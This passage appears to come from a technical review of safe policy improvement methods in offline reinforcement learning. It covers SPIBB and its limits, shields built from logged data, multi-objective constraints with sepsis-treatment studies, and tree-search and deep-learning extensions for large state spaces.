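Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. The game lasts 20 rounds, and the player gains a point for each win and loses one for each loss. After the player chooses rock, the opponent plays paper with probability 0.4 and rock or scissors with probability 0.3 each. The best reply is scissors, which gains 0.1 points per round on average, while paper gains nothing. But if the opponent played rock in more than a third of the logged rounds that follow a rock by the player, paper looks better than scissors. With 200 such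 rounds pooled, the chance of this is about 16%. The new policy then gives the wrong reply in every state that follows a rock. Separate estimates for each state would be wrong in some states and right in others, so a whole run would seldom go this badly.

With 1,000 pooled rounds, the chance falls to about 1%. Consistent with this, when the researchers raised N_min to 1,000 for this game, the deep losses largely disappeared, and pooling still needed far less data than standard SPIBB.

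Engelen and colleagues also point out that every loss stayed within the allowed zeta, which is hardly reassuring because zeta was so large. At delta = 0.05, it was about 2,895 in Taxi. With N_min at 200, the first term of the Taxi bound alone exceeds the largest possible loss for any discount factor above about 0.2. In rock-paper-scissors, zeta was 41.36, or 19.09 with the higher threshold. Even the worst policy loses only about 0.1 points per round against this opponent, so no policy can do more than about four points worse than another over 20 rounds.

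### If the assumed structure is wrong

Suppose the grid has a few wet tiles where the robot slips half the time, against 5% elsewhere, and the user assumes a single slip probability. If 5% of the logged moves are on wet tiles, the pooled estimate settles at about 7%. The planner may then send the robot along a ledge over wet tiles, based on a predicted slip rate of one in 14 moves when the true rate is one in two. More data would only make the 7% estimate more precise, and a higher N_min wouldn't help either. The safety guarantee no longer applies, because the true system isn't among the models the proof covers.

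The user can find some of these mistakes in the logs. If 20 of 40 logged moves on wet tiles resulted in slips, and the pooled estimate predicts three, the user can give those tiles their own parameter. But pooling saves the most data for state-action pairs with few or no samples of their own, where the assumption is impossible to check.

Omitting a parent from a factored model causes the same kind of damage. If an open door lets heat from a distant room reach room 1, but the model leaves out that dependence, the estimates for room 1 average over states that behave differently.

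Pruning can remove an action it should keep if the user leaves out a possible outcome. Suppose the buyer of the scrapped machine sometimes doesn't pay. The worst case for scrapping is then zero, and the worst-case value of the state falls to 2.5, the value of a bad repair. Ignoring the wear might earn 2.8, so the algorithm shouldn't have removed it. Later logs from the new policy wouldn't help correct the mistake, because they wouldn't include the removed action.

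In all three cases it's safer to assume too little structure than too much. An unnecessary parent or a separate parameter requires more data, and allowing for an outcome that can't happen only makes pruning more cautious.

A user can also try to infer the possible outcomes from data. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) study a related problem, checking a system's properties by simulating it. Knowing which transitions are possible lets them skip probabilities that can't affect the answer. Together with better statistics, this cut the samples needed for one network protocol from 61,140 to 455. When they don't know the possible transitions, they need a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur. If that minimum is 1 in 100, for example, 299 samples of an action without a new outcome are enough to rule out another outcome with 95% confidence. That is more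 than the N_min of 200 in the 2025 experiments, and the user would need that many samples for each action whose outcomes are in doubt.

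## Adding limits on dangerous outcomes

The guarantee of safe policy improvement covers only the average score. A delivery robot's new policy can therefore pass even if the robot crashes on one trip in 100, as long as the other 99 score high enough to make up for it. The designer could increase the penalty for a crash until this policy fails, but many organisations would rather limit how often crashes happen than choose a penalty for them.

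SPIBB also keeps repeating the baseline's own dangerous actions if the logs contain too few examples to unfreeze them.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen address both problems in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They use the logs to compute a shield, a rule that removes every action with too high a risk of leading to an unsafe state. They then run SPIBB on the remaining actions. A held-out test can also enforce a limit on harm, but it accepts or rejects a whole policy, while a shield removes individual actions before optimisation starts.

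### Building a shield from the logs

Besides the logs, the user supplies a list of unsafe states (the robot has crashed), a list of target states (it has delivered the parcel) and the transition graph, which shows the possible next states for each action. The user also sets theta, the highest acceptable risk.

The first step is to build an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The range extends on both sides of the estimated probability by

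margin = √( ln(2 / delta_T) / (2 × N(s,a)) )

This is Hoeffding's inequality. The user chooses delta_I, the accepted probability that at least one range in the model misses the true value, and delta_T is delta_I divided by the number of transitions in the graph. Each next state has its own range, whereas the admissible sets of Petrik and colleagues had one error bar for all the next states of an action together. The formula therefore has no 2^|S| term and grows only slowly with the size of the problem.

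Suppose the robot can reach the depot by a ramp or along a ledge, and on either route it arrives or falls. The logs contain 2,000 trips by the ramp with 40 falls, and 50 trips along the ledge with one fall, so the observed fall rate is 2% on both. With delta_I at 0.1 and four transitions, the margin is 0.033 for the ramp and 0.209 for the ledge. The true risk of falling could therefore be as high as 5.3% on the ramp and 22.9% on the ledge.

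The second step computes a worst-case probability of safe arrival for every action, meaning the probability of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe state first:

arrive(s,a) = minimum, over all probabilities within the ranges, of [ sum over next states s′ of P(s′) × arrive(s′) ]

Here arrive(s′) is 1 for a target state and 0 for an unsafe state. For any other state, it is the highest arrive(s′,a) among the actions available there. The program repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing.

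In the third step, the shield keeps an action only if

arrive(s,a) > 1 − theta

With theta at 0.2, the ramp passes with 0.947 and the ledge fails with 0.771. If its fall rate stayed the same, the ledge would pass after about 70 trips. An action missing from the logs can pass only if every state it might lead to is safe enough.

If no action in a state passes, the program keeps the safest one, along with any others that are nearly as safe.

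Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary for rare events because it ignores how little they vary. To show that an action's risk is below 3%, the margin formula needs about 2,400 trips without a fall. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs 144 at the same confidence. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and mention that tighter intervals may be possible. For an organisation with a strict limit, the choice of interval would be the first thing to change.

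(Their program also adds a few imaginary observations of every possible outcome before it estimates the probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency and not to this adjusted estimate, so the proof isn't quite exact. In these experiments the adjustment should usually be smaller than the margin, so it probably matters little in practice.)

### Running SPIBB on the remaining actions

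The fourth step shields the baseline by setting the probability of each blocked action to zero and splitting the freed probability equally among the remaining actions in the same state. SPIBB then runs as usual, with the shielded baseline in place of the original.

In the earlier example with four actions, the baseline's probabilities were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and SPIBB froze actions 2 and 4 because they had few observations. Suppose the shield blocks action 4. Its probability of 0.1 is divided equally among the other three actions, so the shielded baseline's probabilities are 0.433, 0.333, 0.233 and 0. Action 2 is still frozen, now at 0.333, and SPIBB gives the remaining 0.667 to action 3, which has a higher estimated value than action 1.

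The robot therefore stops using a blocked action even if it rarely appears in the logs, which plain SPIBB can't do. However, the equal split also raises the probability of action 2, which has only four observations. Such an action has passed the shield, so it shouldn't be dangerous, but its reward may still be poor.

The same method works with other algorithms. Galesloot and colleagues also shielded DUIPI, which penalises uncertain actions, by giving every blocked action a value of minus infinity.

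### What the two guarantees cover

The safety guarantee is

P( every action that passes has a true arrive(s,a) of at least 1 − theta ) ≥ 1 − delta_I

The theorem holds because the true probabilities all lie within their ranges with probability at least 1 − delta_I, and when they do, the true chance of safe arrival can't be lower than the worst case. The theorem assumes that at least one action passes in every state.

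The performance guarantee has the usual form, except that it refers to the shielded baseline:

P( performance of the new policy ≥ performance of the shielded baseline − zeta ) ≥ 1 − delta

The new policy can therefore do worse than the policy the organisation uses now. Suppose the shield blocks action 3 instead of action 4. The shielded baseline then chooses the four actions with probabilities 0.467, 0.367, 0 and 0.167, and SPIBB can't improve on it because action 1 is the only unfrozen action left. If action 2 is actually worth nothing, the average decision is worth 0.55, compared with 0.85 under the original baseline. The guarantee still holds because it is relative to the shielded baseline, so an organisation that also wants to keep its current level of performance has to compare the two baselines separately.

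Galesloot and colleagues don't give a separate proof of the performance guarantee, and SPIBB's proof doesn't quite apply. It assumes that the frozen actions occur in the logs as often as the new policy will take them. Here the logs come from the original baseline, but the shield has changed how often the new policy takes those actions.

The safety guarantee needs much less data than the performance guarantee, at least for a loose limit. In an environment with 50 states, four actions and four next states per action, an action with one unsafe outcome needs at least 121 samples to pass at theta = 0.2 and delta_I = 0.1, whereas SPIBB's performance bound needed millions of samples. But the margins add up over the steps of a route. If even the safest route has ten steps that could each end in an unsafe state, each step needs about 10,000 samples, even if the data contain no unsafe outcomes.

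The guarantee also requires the two lists and the graph to be correct. As with pruning, the user must include every possible outcome. If an engineer forgets that the ramp can ice over, the shield will treat ice as impossible.

### Tests on four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB and DUIPI on four simulated problems, with delta_I at 0.1. They ran each experiment 1,000 times.

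| Benchmark | States | Actions | Unsafe outcome | N_min | theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 50 | 4 | Entering one of five traps | 3 | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken river | 26 | 5 | Going over the waterfall | 7 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 4 | Falling into a hole | 3 | 0.2 |
| Pacman | 118,000 | 4 | Meeting a ghost | 3 | 0.01 |

With small datasets, the shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones both on average and in the worst runs, and the gain was generally larger in the worst runs. With large datasets, the two usually performed about equally well.

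The difference was greatest in Pacman, where the player crosses a seven-by-seven maze while two ghosts move at random. The worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

With small datasets from Frozen Lake, the shielded methods learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal. They scored just above zero, while the unshielded methods also missed the goal and sometimes fell into a hole.

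These are good results, but the comparison favours the shield in two ways. The shielded versions received the transition graph and the list of unsafe states, which plain SPIBB doesn't. The baselines were also weak. In three of the four problems, the baseline chose its actions at random half the time, so copying it meant running into hazards. The rest of the time it followed a simple rule or, in the random environments, the optimal policy. A shield would have less to correct where the existing policy is already good, as in a well-run factory.

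The researchers judged safety from the score. Unsafe states were the only ones with negative rewards, so a policy with a negative score must sometimes end up in one. But a policy that usually reaches the goal can still get a positive score even if it falls into a hole on some runs.

The theorem may also explain little of the Pacman result. At theta = 0.01, an action with one fatal outcome needs roughly 80,000 samples in the same state before it can pass. The shield probably relied mostly on the graph and on the rule for states where no action passes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

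In the river example, the safety rule required the boat to reach the edge of the waterfall without going over. Once the boat reaches the edge, it has met the rule, even if it falls afterward. A process that never finishes needs a different rule, such as never entering an unsafe state, and the method allows such rules.

The best limit also depends on the amount of data. The researchers chose values of theta that worked well on small datasets and kept them fixed as the datasets grew. In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline got worse with more data, because the ranges narrowed and the shield began to allow risky actions it had blocked before.

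### Allowed risks can add up

The limit applies to each decision separately. The value arrive(s,a) assumes that the robot takes the safest possible actions from then on, but the new policy doesn't have to take them.

Suppose the robot's route has ten crossings. At each one it can wait for a signal, which is safe, or cut across, which is faster but ends in a crash 15% of the time. If it doesn't crash, it could wait at every remaining crossing, so cutting across has a safe-arrival probability of 0.85. With theta at 0.2 and enough data, the shield allows cutting across at all ten crossings. If the reward favours speed, the new policy cuts across every time and arrives safely with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

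Lowering theta to 0.1 blocks this shortcut but still allows one with a 9% risk of a crash, and taking ten such shortcuts carries a 61% chance of at least one crash.

Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) adapt the shield to a system that learns while it runs. They also ignore past risk, and they warn that the system may still reach a state where the limit no longer holds.

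Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can solve this problem completely. In their five-state example, the robot starts in the left yard or the right yard with equal probability, and in each yard it can drive safely or crash for certain. The probability of a crash may not exceed 50%. A policy that crashes only in the left yard meets this limit, and so does one that crashes only in the right yard. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy must therefore allow the crash in both yards, so it also allows a policy that crashes every time.

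Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, in some systems every shield either lets an unacceptable policy through or interferes with an acceptable one. They also build shields from logs by adding one recorded choice at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. This method requires known transition probabilities.

Another solution is to keep track of the risk already taken. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each state includes the level of risk still allowed from that point, and *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget for expected costs. With a total limit of 20%, a robot that survives a shortcut with a 15% risk has 5.9% left for the rest of the trip, so it can't take another. A theorem in *RECREG* (2026) covers a simpler scheme that gives each step its own risk budget. If the budgets add up to no more than the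 total limit, and a safe backup policy is available from the start, the total risk stays within the limit. With the same 20% limit, ten steps could have 2% each, which rules out the 15% shortcut.

The impossibility result applies to shields that see only one run of an unknown policy. Safe policy improvement is an easier case because the complete policy exists before anyone deploys it, so an organisation can calculate the policy's total worst-case risk in the same interval MDP. The calculation is the same as before, except that arrive(s) becomes the average over the new policy's actions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the value of the safest action. For the ten crossings, this would give a crash risk of at least 80%, and the organisation could reject the policy or lower theta.

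This check doesn't need fresh data. The ranges in the interval MDP hold for all transitions at once with probability at least 1 − delta_I, so the result is valid for any policy, including one computed from the same logs. In a large system the worst case may be too pessimistic to be useful, but the organisation would find that out before deployment.

### Requiring no loss on any measure

A shield suits dangers that take the form of a state to avoid. Other harms build up gradually, such as side effects, energy use or days in hospital. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, treat each of these as a separate reward and require the new policy to match the baseline on all of them:

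P( for every measure k, performance of the new policy on k > performance of the baseline on k − zeta ) > 1 − delta

The method searches the policies that meet this condition for the one with the highest weighted sum of the measures. The user chooses the weights.

A weighted sum alone wouldn't protect each measure. If a treatment improves symptoms by 5 points and worsens side effects by 2, the sum with equal weights still rises by 3. When each measure has its own condition, badly chosen weights can lead to a less useful policy, but they can't make it acceptable to leave patients worse off on one of the measures.

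The algorithm builds on Soft-SPIBB, which limits changes at poorly understood state-action pairs with a budget, epsilon. It solves a linear program in each state, with one extra condition for every measure k:

sum over actions a of [ new probability of a × advantage_k(s,a) ] ≥ 0

The advantage is M-hat's estimate of how much better the patient would do on measure k if the doctor took action a now and followed the baseline afterwards than if the doctor followed the baseline throughout. Adding measures barely widens the error bars, because the number of measures appears only inside a logarithm.

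According to the paper, the loss on each measure is at most epsilon × V_max / (1 − gamma) with probability at least 1 − delta. The proof applies the Soft-SPIBB theorem to each measure. Unlike in Soft-SPIBB, running several rounds doesn't break the proof, because the extra conditions always use the baseline's values. But the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to action values computed from M-hat, so the guarantee remains unproved. Scholl and colleagues found the same mistake in the original theorem. Averaging logged returns separately for each measure, as in the repaired soft algorithm, should fix this.

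Multi-objective SPIBB counts harm over the whole run, so it can handle the ten crossings. If the baseline always waits for the signal, cutting across has a negative advantage on the crash measure, and the algorithm rules out any chance of it. But if the baseline cuts across every time, the new policy may do so too, because the method only prevents harm beyond what the baseline already causes.

Satija and colleagues describe an extension for fixed limits. It adds the predicted improvement to the baseline's estimated performance, subtracts an error term and outputs "no solution found" if the result doesn't meet the limit. The extension would almost never find a solution with the error term from SPIBB's theorem, because that term exceeded the largest possible return in all the earlier examples.

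Their 2021 experiments used a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 30% chance of being a pit. One measure rewarded reaching the goal quickly, and the other counted steps spent in pits. They tested 100 random grids, varying the weights, the baselines and the number of trajectories, which ranged from 10 to 2,000. A run failed if the new policy did worse than the baseline on either measure.

Optimising the weighted sum failed often at every dataset size. Adding the conditions on each measure without a budget reduced failures only on larger datasets. With a suitable budget, multi-objective SPIBB kept its failure rate below the allowed 10% at every size, as did a version of the held-out test with a separate bound for each measure. With both methods tuned, multi-objective SPIBB found larger improvements than the held-out test from the same data.

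With more than 17 measures, both methods became so cautious that they could usually do no better than return the baseline. The conditions are probably a bigger cause of this than the error bars. The algorithm applies every condition in every state, so it rejects a change that slightly worsens one measure in one state, even if a change elsewhere would more than make up for it. The more measures there are, the fewer changes meet all the conditions.

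### Two studies of sepsis treatment

Satija and colleagues also applied their method to the records of 20,954 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The actions were 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The first measure was survival, and the second penalised treatments that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data for a given type of patient.

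| Policy | Estimated survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum, survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The policy in the second row has by far the best survival score, but its recommendations are hard to believe. The researchers grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states, and in 722 of them doctors most often gave no vasopressors. This policy would give vasopressors in 562 of those 722 states, compared with 93 for the policy in the last row.

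The last row is little evidence about SPIBB, even though it looks like the best result. Its scores are identical to those of a version with no budget, so after tuning, the budget no longer restricted the policy. The second measure, which steers the policy away from rare treatments, produced the result instead. When all the weight was on survival, the budget did restrict the policy, and the estimated gain over the doctors was small. All the scores are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn against concluding that the policies are ready for use in hospitals.

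*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents OGSRL, a newer method that also combines caution about rare data with medical limits. OGSRL keeps the policy close to combinations of patient condition and treatment that appear in the records. It restricts the conditions as well as the treatments because a series of ordinary treatments can still lead to a condition that the records don't cover. It also limits how far blood oxygen may fall below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

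On 18,923 intensive care stays from the same hospital database, they estimate mortality at 1.4% under their policy and 6.3% under the doctors' care, a relative reduction of 78%. No patient was treated using this policy. Its choices matched the doctors' on only about 55% of decisions, so the records contain few patients whose entire treatment matched what it recommended.

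## Working with state spaces too large to count

SPIBB needs a table with a row for every state-action pair. The table supplies the counts that determine which pairs to freeze, as well as the frequencies in M-hat and the error bars in the safety theorem. With too many states, SPIBB runs out of time or memory because it has to evaluate and improve the policy in every state.

Counts are even less useful when states are continuous. If the clinic recorded blood pressure, weight and a dozen laboratory values, no two visits would match exactly, so every count would be 0 or 1. At any threshold above 1, SPIBB would treat every state-action pair as too rare to change and return the baseline policy.

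The held-out test doesn't use the table, so its guarantee holds in any state space, but it still needs a lot of data when trajectories are long. Several methods adapt SPIBB's approach to work without a complete table, but most of them lose some or all of the guarantee.

### Pseudo-counts and SPIBB-DQN

In their 2019 paper, Laroche and colleagues also adapted SPIBB to neural networks. They started from DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a network to predict the value Q(s,a) of each action from the measurements that describe a state. For each logged step, DQN moves its prediction towards a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. SPIBB-DQN uses a different target:

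target = r + gamma × [ sum over frozen actions a′ of b(a′|s′) × Q(s′,a′) + U × (highest Q(s′,a′) among unfrozen actions) ]

Here s′ is the next state, b is the baseline and U is the baseline's total probability for the unfrozen actions in s′.

Suppose the next state is the earlier one with four actions, where the estimated values are 1, 3, 2 and 0.5 and actions 2 and 4 are frozen at 0.3 and 0.1. With gamma at 0.9, SPIBB-DQN adds 0.9 × (0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2), or about 1.94, to the reward. DQN adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, as if the policy would always take action 2, which has only four observations.

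Laroche and colleagues proved that in a finite MDP this target leads to the same values as ordinary SPIBB. The safety theorem therefore still applies with a table and real counts.

For continuous states, one method replaces the count with a pseudo-count, which gives partial credit for similar states. For a given action in the current state, each logged step with that action adds 1 minus the distance between its state and the current one, or 0 if the distance is more than 1. Steps at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3 would add 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, for a pseudo-count of 1.4.

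The safety guarantee no longer holds here. A pseudo-count of 8 can come from eight visits to the same state or from 80 visits to states at a distance of 0.9, where the action may have different effects. Accelerating may be harmless at one speed and cause a crash at a slightly higher one, yet every logged example at the lower speed raises the pseudo-count at the higher speed. The pseudo-count also depends on the units, since switching from metres to centimetres makes every distance 100 times larger. Even with perfect counts, the network's predictions would contain errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

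The evidence for SPIBB-DQN is therefore experimental. In the 2019 test, the policy controlled a simulated helicopter by selecting among nine combinations of thrust. Each run started with a random position and velocity. A run ended with a reward of −1 if the helicopter went too fast. Otherwise it ended when the helicopter left the area, and the reward depended on where it left. The baseline was a DQN policy from an unfinished training run, with some randomness added.

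The researchers did 300 runs with datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions. Plain DQN did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average at any threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The reward-adjusted MDP didn't work at any of the penalties they tried.

This is a large improvement over plain DQN, but the worst 10% of 300 runs is only 30 runs, so the test can't show whether failures are rarer than 1%. The researchers also estimated each policy's score from a limited number of flights, which adds noise to the worst results.

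A second test used the same baseline but varied the noise, the random disturbances to the helicopter's movement. SPIBB-DQN helped less when there was little noise, because the baseline was already doing well. With more noise than usual, SPIBB-DQN still improved on the baseline safely.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) reports that Soft-SPIBB, which replaces the threshold with a budget for changes, did especially well in a continuous-state benchmark. It also proves safety bounds for when the user has to estimate the baseline from the logs, but only for finite MDPs.

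Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) developed later deep versions of SPIBB that replace counts with estimates of uncertainty. A common way to get such an estimate is to train several networks on the same logs and measure how much their predictions differ. This avoids choosing a distance by hand, but the networks may all make the same mistake. SPIBB's theorem requires error bars that cover the true value with a known probability. Agreement between networks doesn't provide that, so the guarantee is lost here too.

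### Computing the policy only where it is needed

If the states are countable but too numerous to process, there is a way to keep SPIBB's rule unchanged. A chess program doesn't work out a move for every possible position before the game starts. It waits for a position to arise and then searches ahead from there. Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, do the same with SPIBB. Their algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, works as follows each time the system reaches a new state:

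1. Simulate many possible futures from this state, using the transition probabilities in M-hat.
2. At each simulated decision, choose a frozen action exactly as often as the baseline would.
3. The rest of the time, choose the unfrozen action with the highest sum of its average simulated return and a bonus. The bonus is larger for actions that the search has tried less often, so that it doesn't dismiss an action after a few unlucky simulations.
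4. After the last simulation, copy the baseline's probabilities for the frozen actions in the current state and give the remaining probability to the unfrozen action with the highest average.
5. Draw an action from these probabilities and carry it out.

The resulting policy provably converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. The safety guarantee therefore holds in the limit but is weaker for any real search, which has to stop after a finite number of simulations. The proof shows how fast the search error shrinks but doesn't give a figure to add to zeta after, for example, 4,000 simulations.

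The algorithm's test problem was a ring of computers similar to the one used for factored SPIBB. At each step, an administrator can restart one machine or do nothing. The logs held 5,000 trajectories, and N_min was 5.

| Machines | States | Share of actions unfrozen | Methods that could compute a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 98% | All |
| 7 | 128 | 49% | All |
| 10 | 1,024 | 18% | All |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12% | SPIBB with dynamic programming, tree search |
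| 13 | 8,192 | 8.5% | Tree search |
| 20 | About 1 million | 6.1% | Tree search |
| 35 | About 34 billion | 4% | Tree search |

With 4,000 simulations, each decision took about 12 seconds on a laptop, which is fast enough for choosing a treatment during a doctor's appointment but far too slow for flying a helicopter. The new policies beat the baseline with 13, 20 and 35 machines, but these results come from only 20 runs per policy.

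The limit of 12 machines for ordinary SPIBB is partly due to the program used, since the Pacman experiment in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* ran SPIBB on 118,000 states. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, by Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, also introduces SDP-SPIBB, a version of ordinary SPIBB with more scalable dynamic programming.

Tree search reduces the computation but not the data needed, because it still counts each state separately. Other tests on this network used trajectories of 15 steps. At that length, 5,000 trajectories contain 75,000 actions, enough to bring at most 15,000 state-action pairs up to a count of five. With 35 machines there are more than a trillion pairs, so the 4% in the table can't be a share of all of them. It is presumably a share of the pairs in states that the system usually visits. Even there, 4% of 36 actions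 is between one and two, and SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there have reached the required count.

Tree search also makes the policy harder to audit, because MCTS-SPIBB never produces a complete policy to compare with the baseline. An auditor can check the frozen probabilities only one decision at a time, and an organisation can't calculate the policy's total worst-case risk in advance, which it could do after using a shield.

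### Teams with too many joint actions

Searching each action separately becomes impossible when one controller directs a whole team. Sixteen delivery drones with ten actions each have 10¹⁶ joint actions. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) extends the tree search to such teams by using two kinds of structure.

One method for teams of agents pools the logs by variable, as factored SPIBB does, and counts each agent's own actions instead of the team's joint actions. This addresses the shortage of data, which tree search alone does not. If any part of a joint action has too little data, the method keeps the old policy's probability for that joint action.

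They also write the value of a joint action as a sum of small terms:

Q(joint action) = sum over agents i of Q_i(a_i) + sum over neighbouring pairs i, j of Q_ij(a_i, a_j)

A method called Max-Plus can then look for the best joint action without listing them all. Each agent sends its neighbours the value it could add for each action they might take. After a few rounds, each agent chooses the action with the highest total. The messages leave out actions with too little data.

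The program doesn't have to list the frozen joint actions either. It draws one joint action from the baseline. If that action is frozen, the team carries it out. Otherwise, Max-Plus replaces it with the best unfrozen one. Each frozen action therefore keeps its baseline probability.

The largest tests had about 10⁴¹ states and 10¹⁶ joint actions. With eight computers in a ring, the new method scored about 22, compared with 13 for the earlier tree search and 12 for the baseline. With 24 and 32 computers, it was the only method that improved on the baseline. In the drone tests, it raised the average score from 458 to 656 with eight drones and from 454 to 748 with 16.

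Freezing mattered most when data were scarce. With only five logged trajectories from the eight-computer ring, the new method scored 13.1, while the same search without freezing scored 10.9, below the baseline. For the drones, even with 5,000 trajectories, the search without freezing still scored below the baseline.

The paper also reports the average of the worst 15% of runs, but these runs appear to be repeated episodes for each dataset size rather than results from many different datasets. If so, they show how much the outcome varies once a policy is in place, but not how often the method would produce a bad policy from an unlucky set of logs, which is the failure delta is supposed to limit.

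A theorem extends SPIBB's guarantee to the new method if the number of simulations goes to infinity, the split into small terms suits the true values, Max-Plus finds the best joint action, and the exploration bonus splits into a separate part for each agent. Whether the bonus can validly be split this way is still an open problem.

Max-Plus is guaranteed to find the best joint action only if the network of neighbours has no loops. A ring is a loop, and the drones form new loops as they move, so the theorem doesn't cover the main tests. The method also worked on a star-shaped network, which has no loops. Variable elimination, an alternative, finds the best joint action on any network, but it was already too slow on a network of 16 computers.

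### DeepSPI

For inputs such as video images, even a factored table is infeasible. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) replace the table with a learned world model and collect new data after every change to the policy. One neural network, the encoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Other networks predict the next list and the reward.

A world model can mislead the new policy in places that the current policy rarely visits. In the paper's example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where all real rewards are negative. The current policy almost never goes there, so the mistake hardly affects the model's average error, but a planner using the model would go straight to that region.

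The encoder can also give two different situations the same description. The paper shows this with a maze with two corridors, one common and one rare. Going up at the end of the common corridor earns a large reward, but doing so at the end of the rare one brings a much larger penalty. A policy that always goes right earns the same in both, so the encoder need not distinguish them. If the policy then learns to go up, it does so in both corridors and earns less on average than before.

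DeepSPI deals with both problems by keeping each update small. For every state and action, the constraint is

2 − C ≤ (new probability of the action) / (current probability of the action) ≤ C

where C is a number slightly above 1. An action that the current policy never takes must stay at zero.

The safety theorem says that the real improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the world model minus zeta, where

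zeta = L × E × [ 1 / (1/D − gamma) + 1 / (1 − gamma) ]

L is the average length of an episode, and D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability. E is the model's average prediction error on the states and actions that the current policy produces, combining errors in rewards and transitions. With gamma at 0.9, D at 1.05 and 20-step episodes, zeta is about 582 × E, so an average error of 0.001 would allow a loss of 0.58.

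This bound contains no counts and doesn't grow with the number of states. SPIBB's theorem requires an accurate estimate for every state-action pair whose probability the new policy may change, while DeepSPI's requires only a small average error over the states the current policy visits. A small update can't change which states are visited very much, so that average is still informative about the new policy.

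The theorem holds only if D is below 1/gamma, which is a severe limit. In the clinic, with gamma at 0.9, one update could raise the share of injections from 1% to at most 1.11%. Reaching 50% would take almost 40 updates, each with new patients. With gamma at 0.99, one update could raise a probability by at most about 1% of its current value.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, enforces the constraint only loosely. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage, usually 10% or 20%. This is much more than the theorem allows at a gamma of 0.99. DeepSPI also subtracts the model's prediction errors from its estimate of how good an action is, so that the same mechanism limits changes to the encoder.

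In the maze, PPO gave the two corridor ends the same description and scored about 4.8, while DeepSPI told them apart and scored about 8. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI matched or beat PPO overall. It also did at least as well as DeepMDP, which trains a similar world model without limiting changes to the encoder, and it predicted what would happen next more accurately than DeepMDP did.

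These are good results for a learning algorithm, but they don't test the safety theorem, because a high final score doesn't show whether any update along the way lowered performance by more than zeta. A variant called DreamSPI uses the theorem more directly by improving the policy entirely inside the world model. It made progress in several games but had a lower median score than the other methods.

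SPIBB works from fixed logs, so its guarantee applies before anyone tries the new policy. DeepSPI has to run every intermediate policy to get data for the next update, and its guarantee compares each policy only with the one just before it. This approach suits a game or a simulator, where bad episodes do little harm, but a clinic would have to try each intermediate policy on its patients. DeepSPI's main theorem also has no delta, because it uses the model's true average error instead of an estimate from limited data. An appendix adds a version with a confidence level.

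### How mainstream offline reinforcement learning differs

Most offline reinforcement learning methods for large problems also keep the new policy close to the logged behaviour. TD3+BC, a widely used example, trains one network, the critic, to predict the value of each action and another, the actor, to choose actions. Training rewards the actor for choosing actions with high predicted values and penalises it for the squared distance between its action and the logged one.

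This penalty resembles Soft-SPIBB's budget, but it is equally strong whether the logs contain two similar examples or 2,000. The user tunes its strength, and no setting corresponds to a delta. Castellini and colleagues point out that none of the mainstream methods they review takes the baseline as an input or guarantees an improvement over it.

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, study whether it's better to move away from the logged behaviour in one large step or several small ones. Their method trains a chain of actors in which the first stays close to the logged actions and each later one stays close to the actor before it. The total step size T is divided equally among the actors, and only the last actor makes decisions after training.

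Several small steps can reach policies that no single step can reach. In one of the paper's examples, an ideal optimiser starts at the point (1, 1) and moves towards the lowest point of a simple curved surface. Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9), but a single step that reaches 1/4 on the first coordinate always ends at 1/7 on the second.

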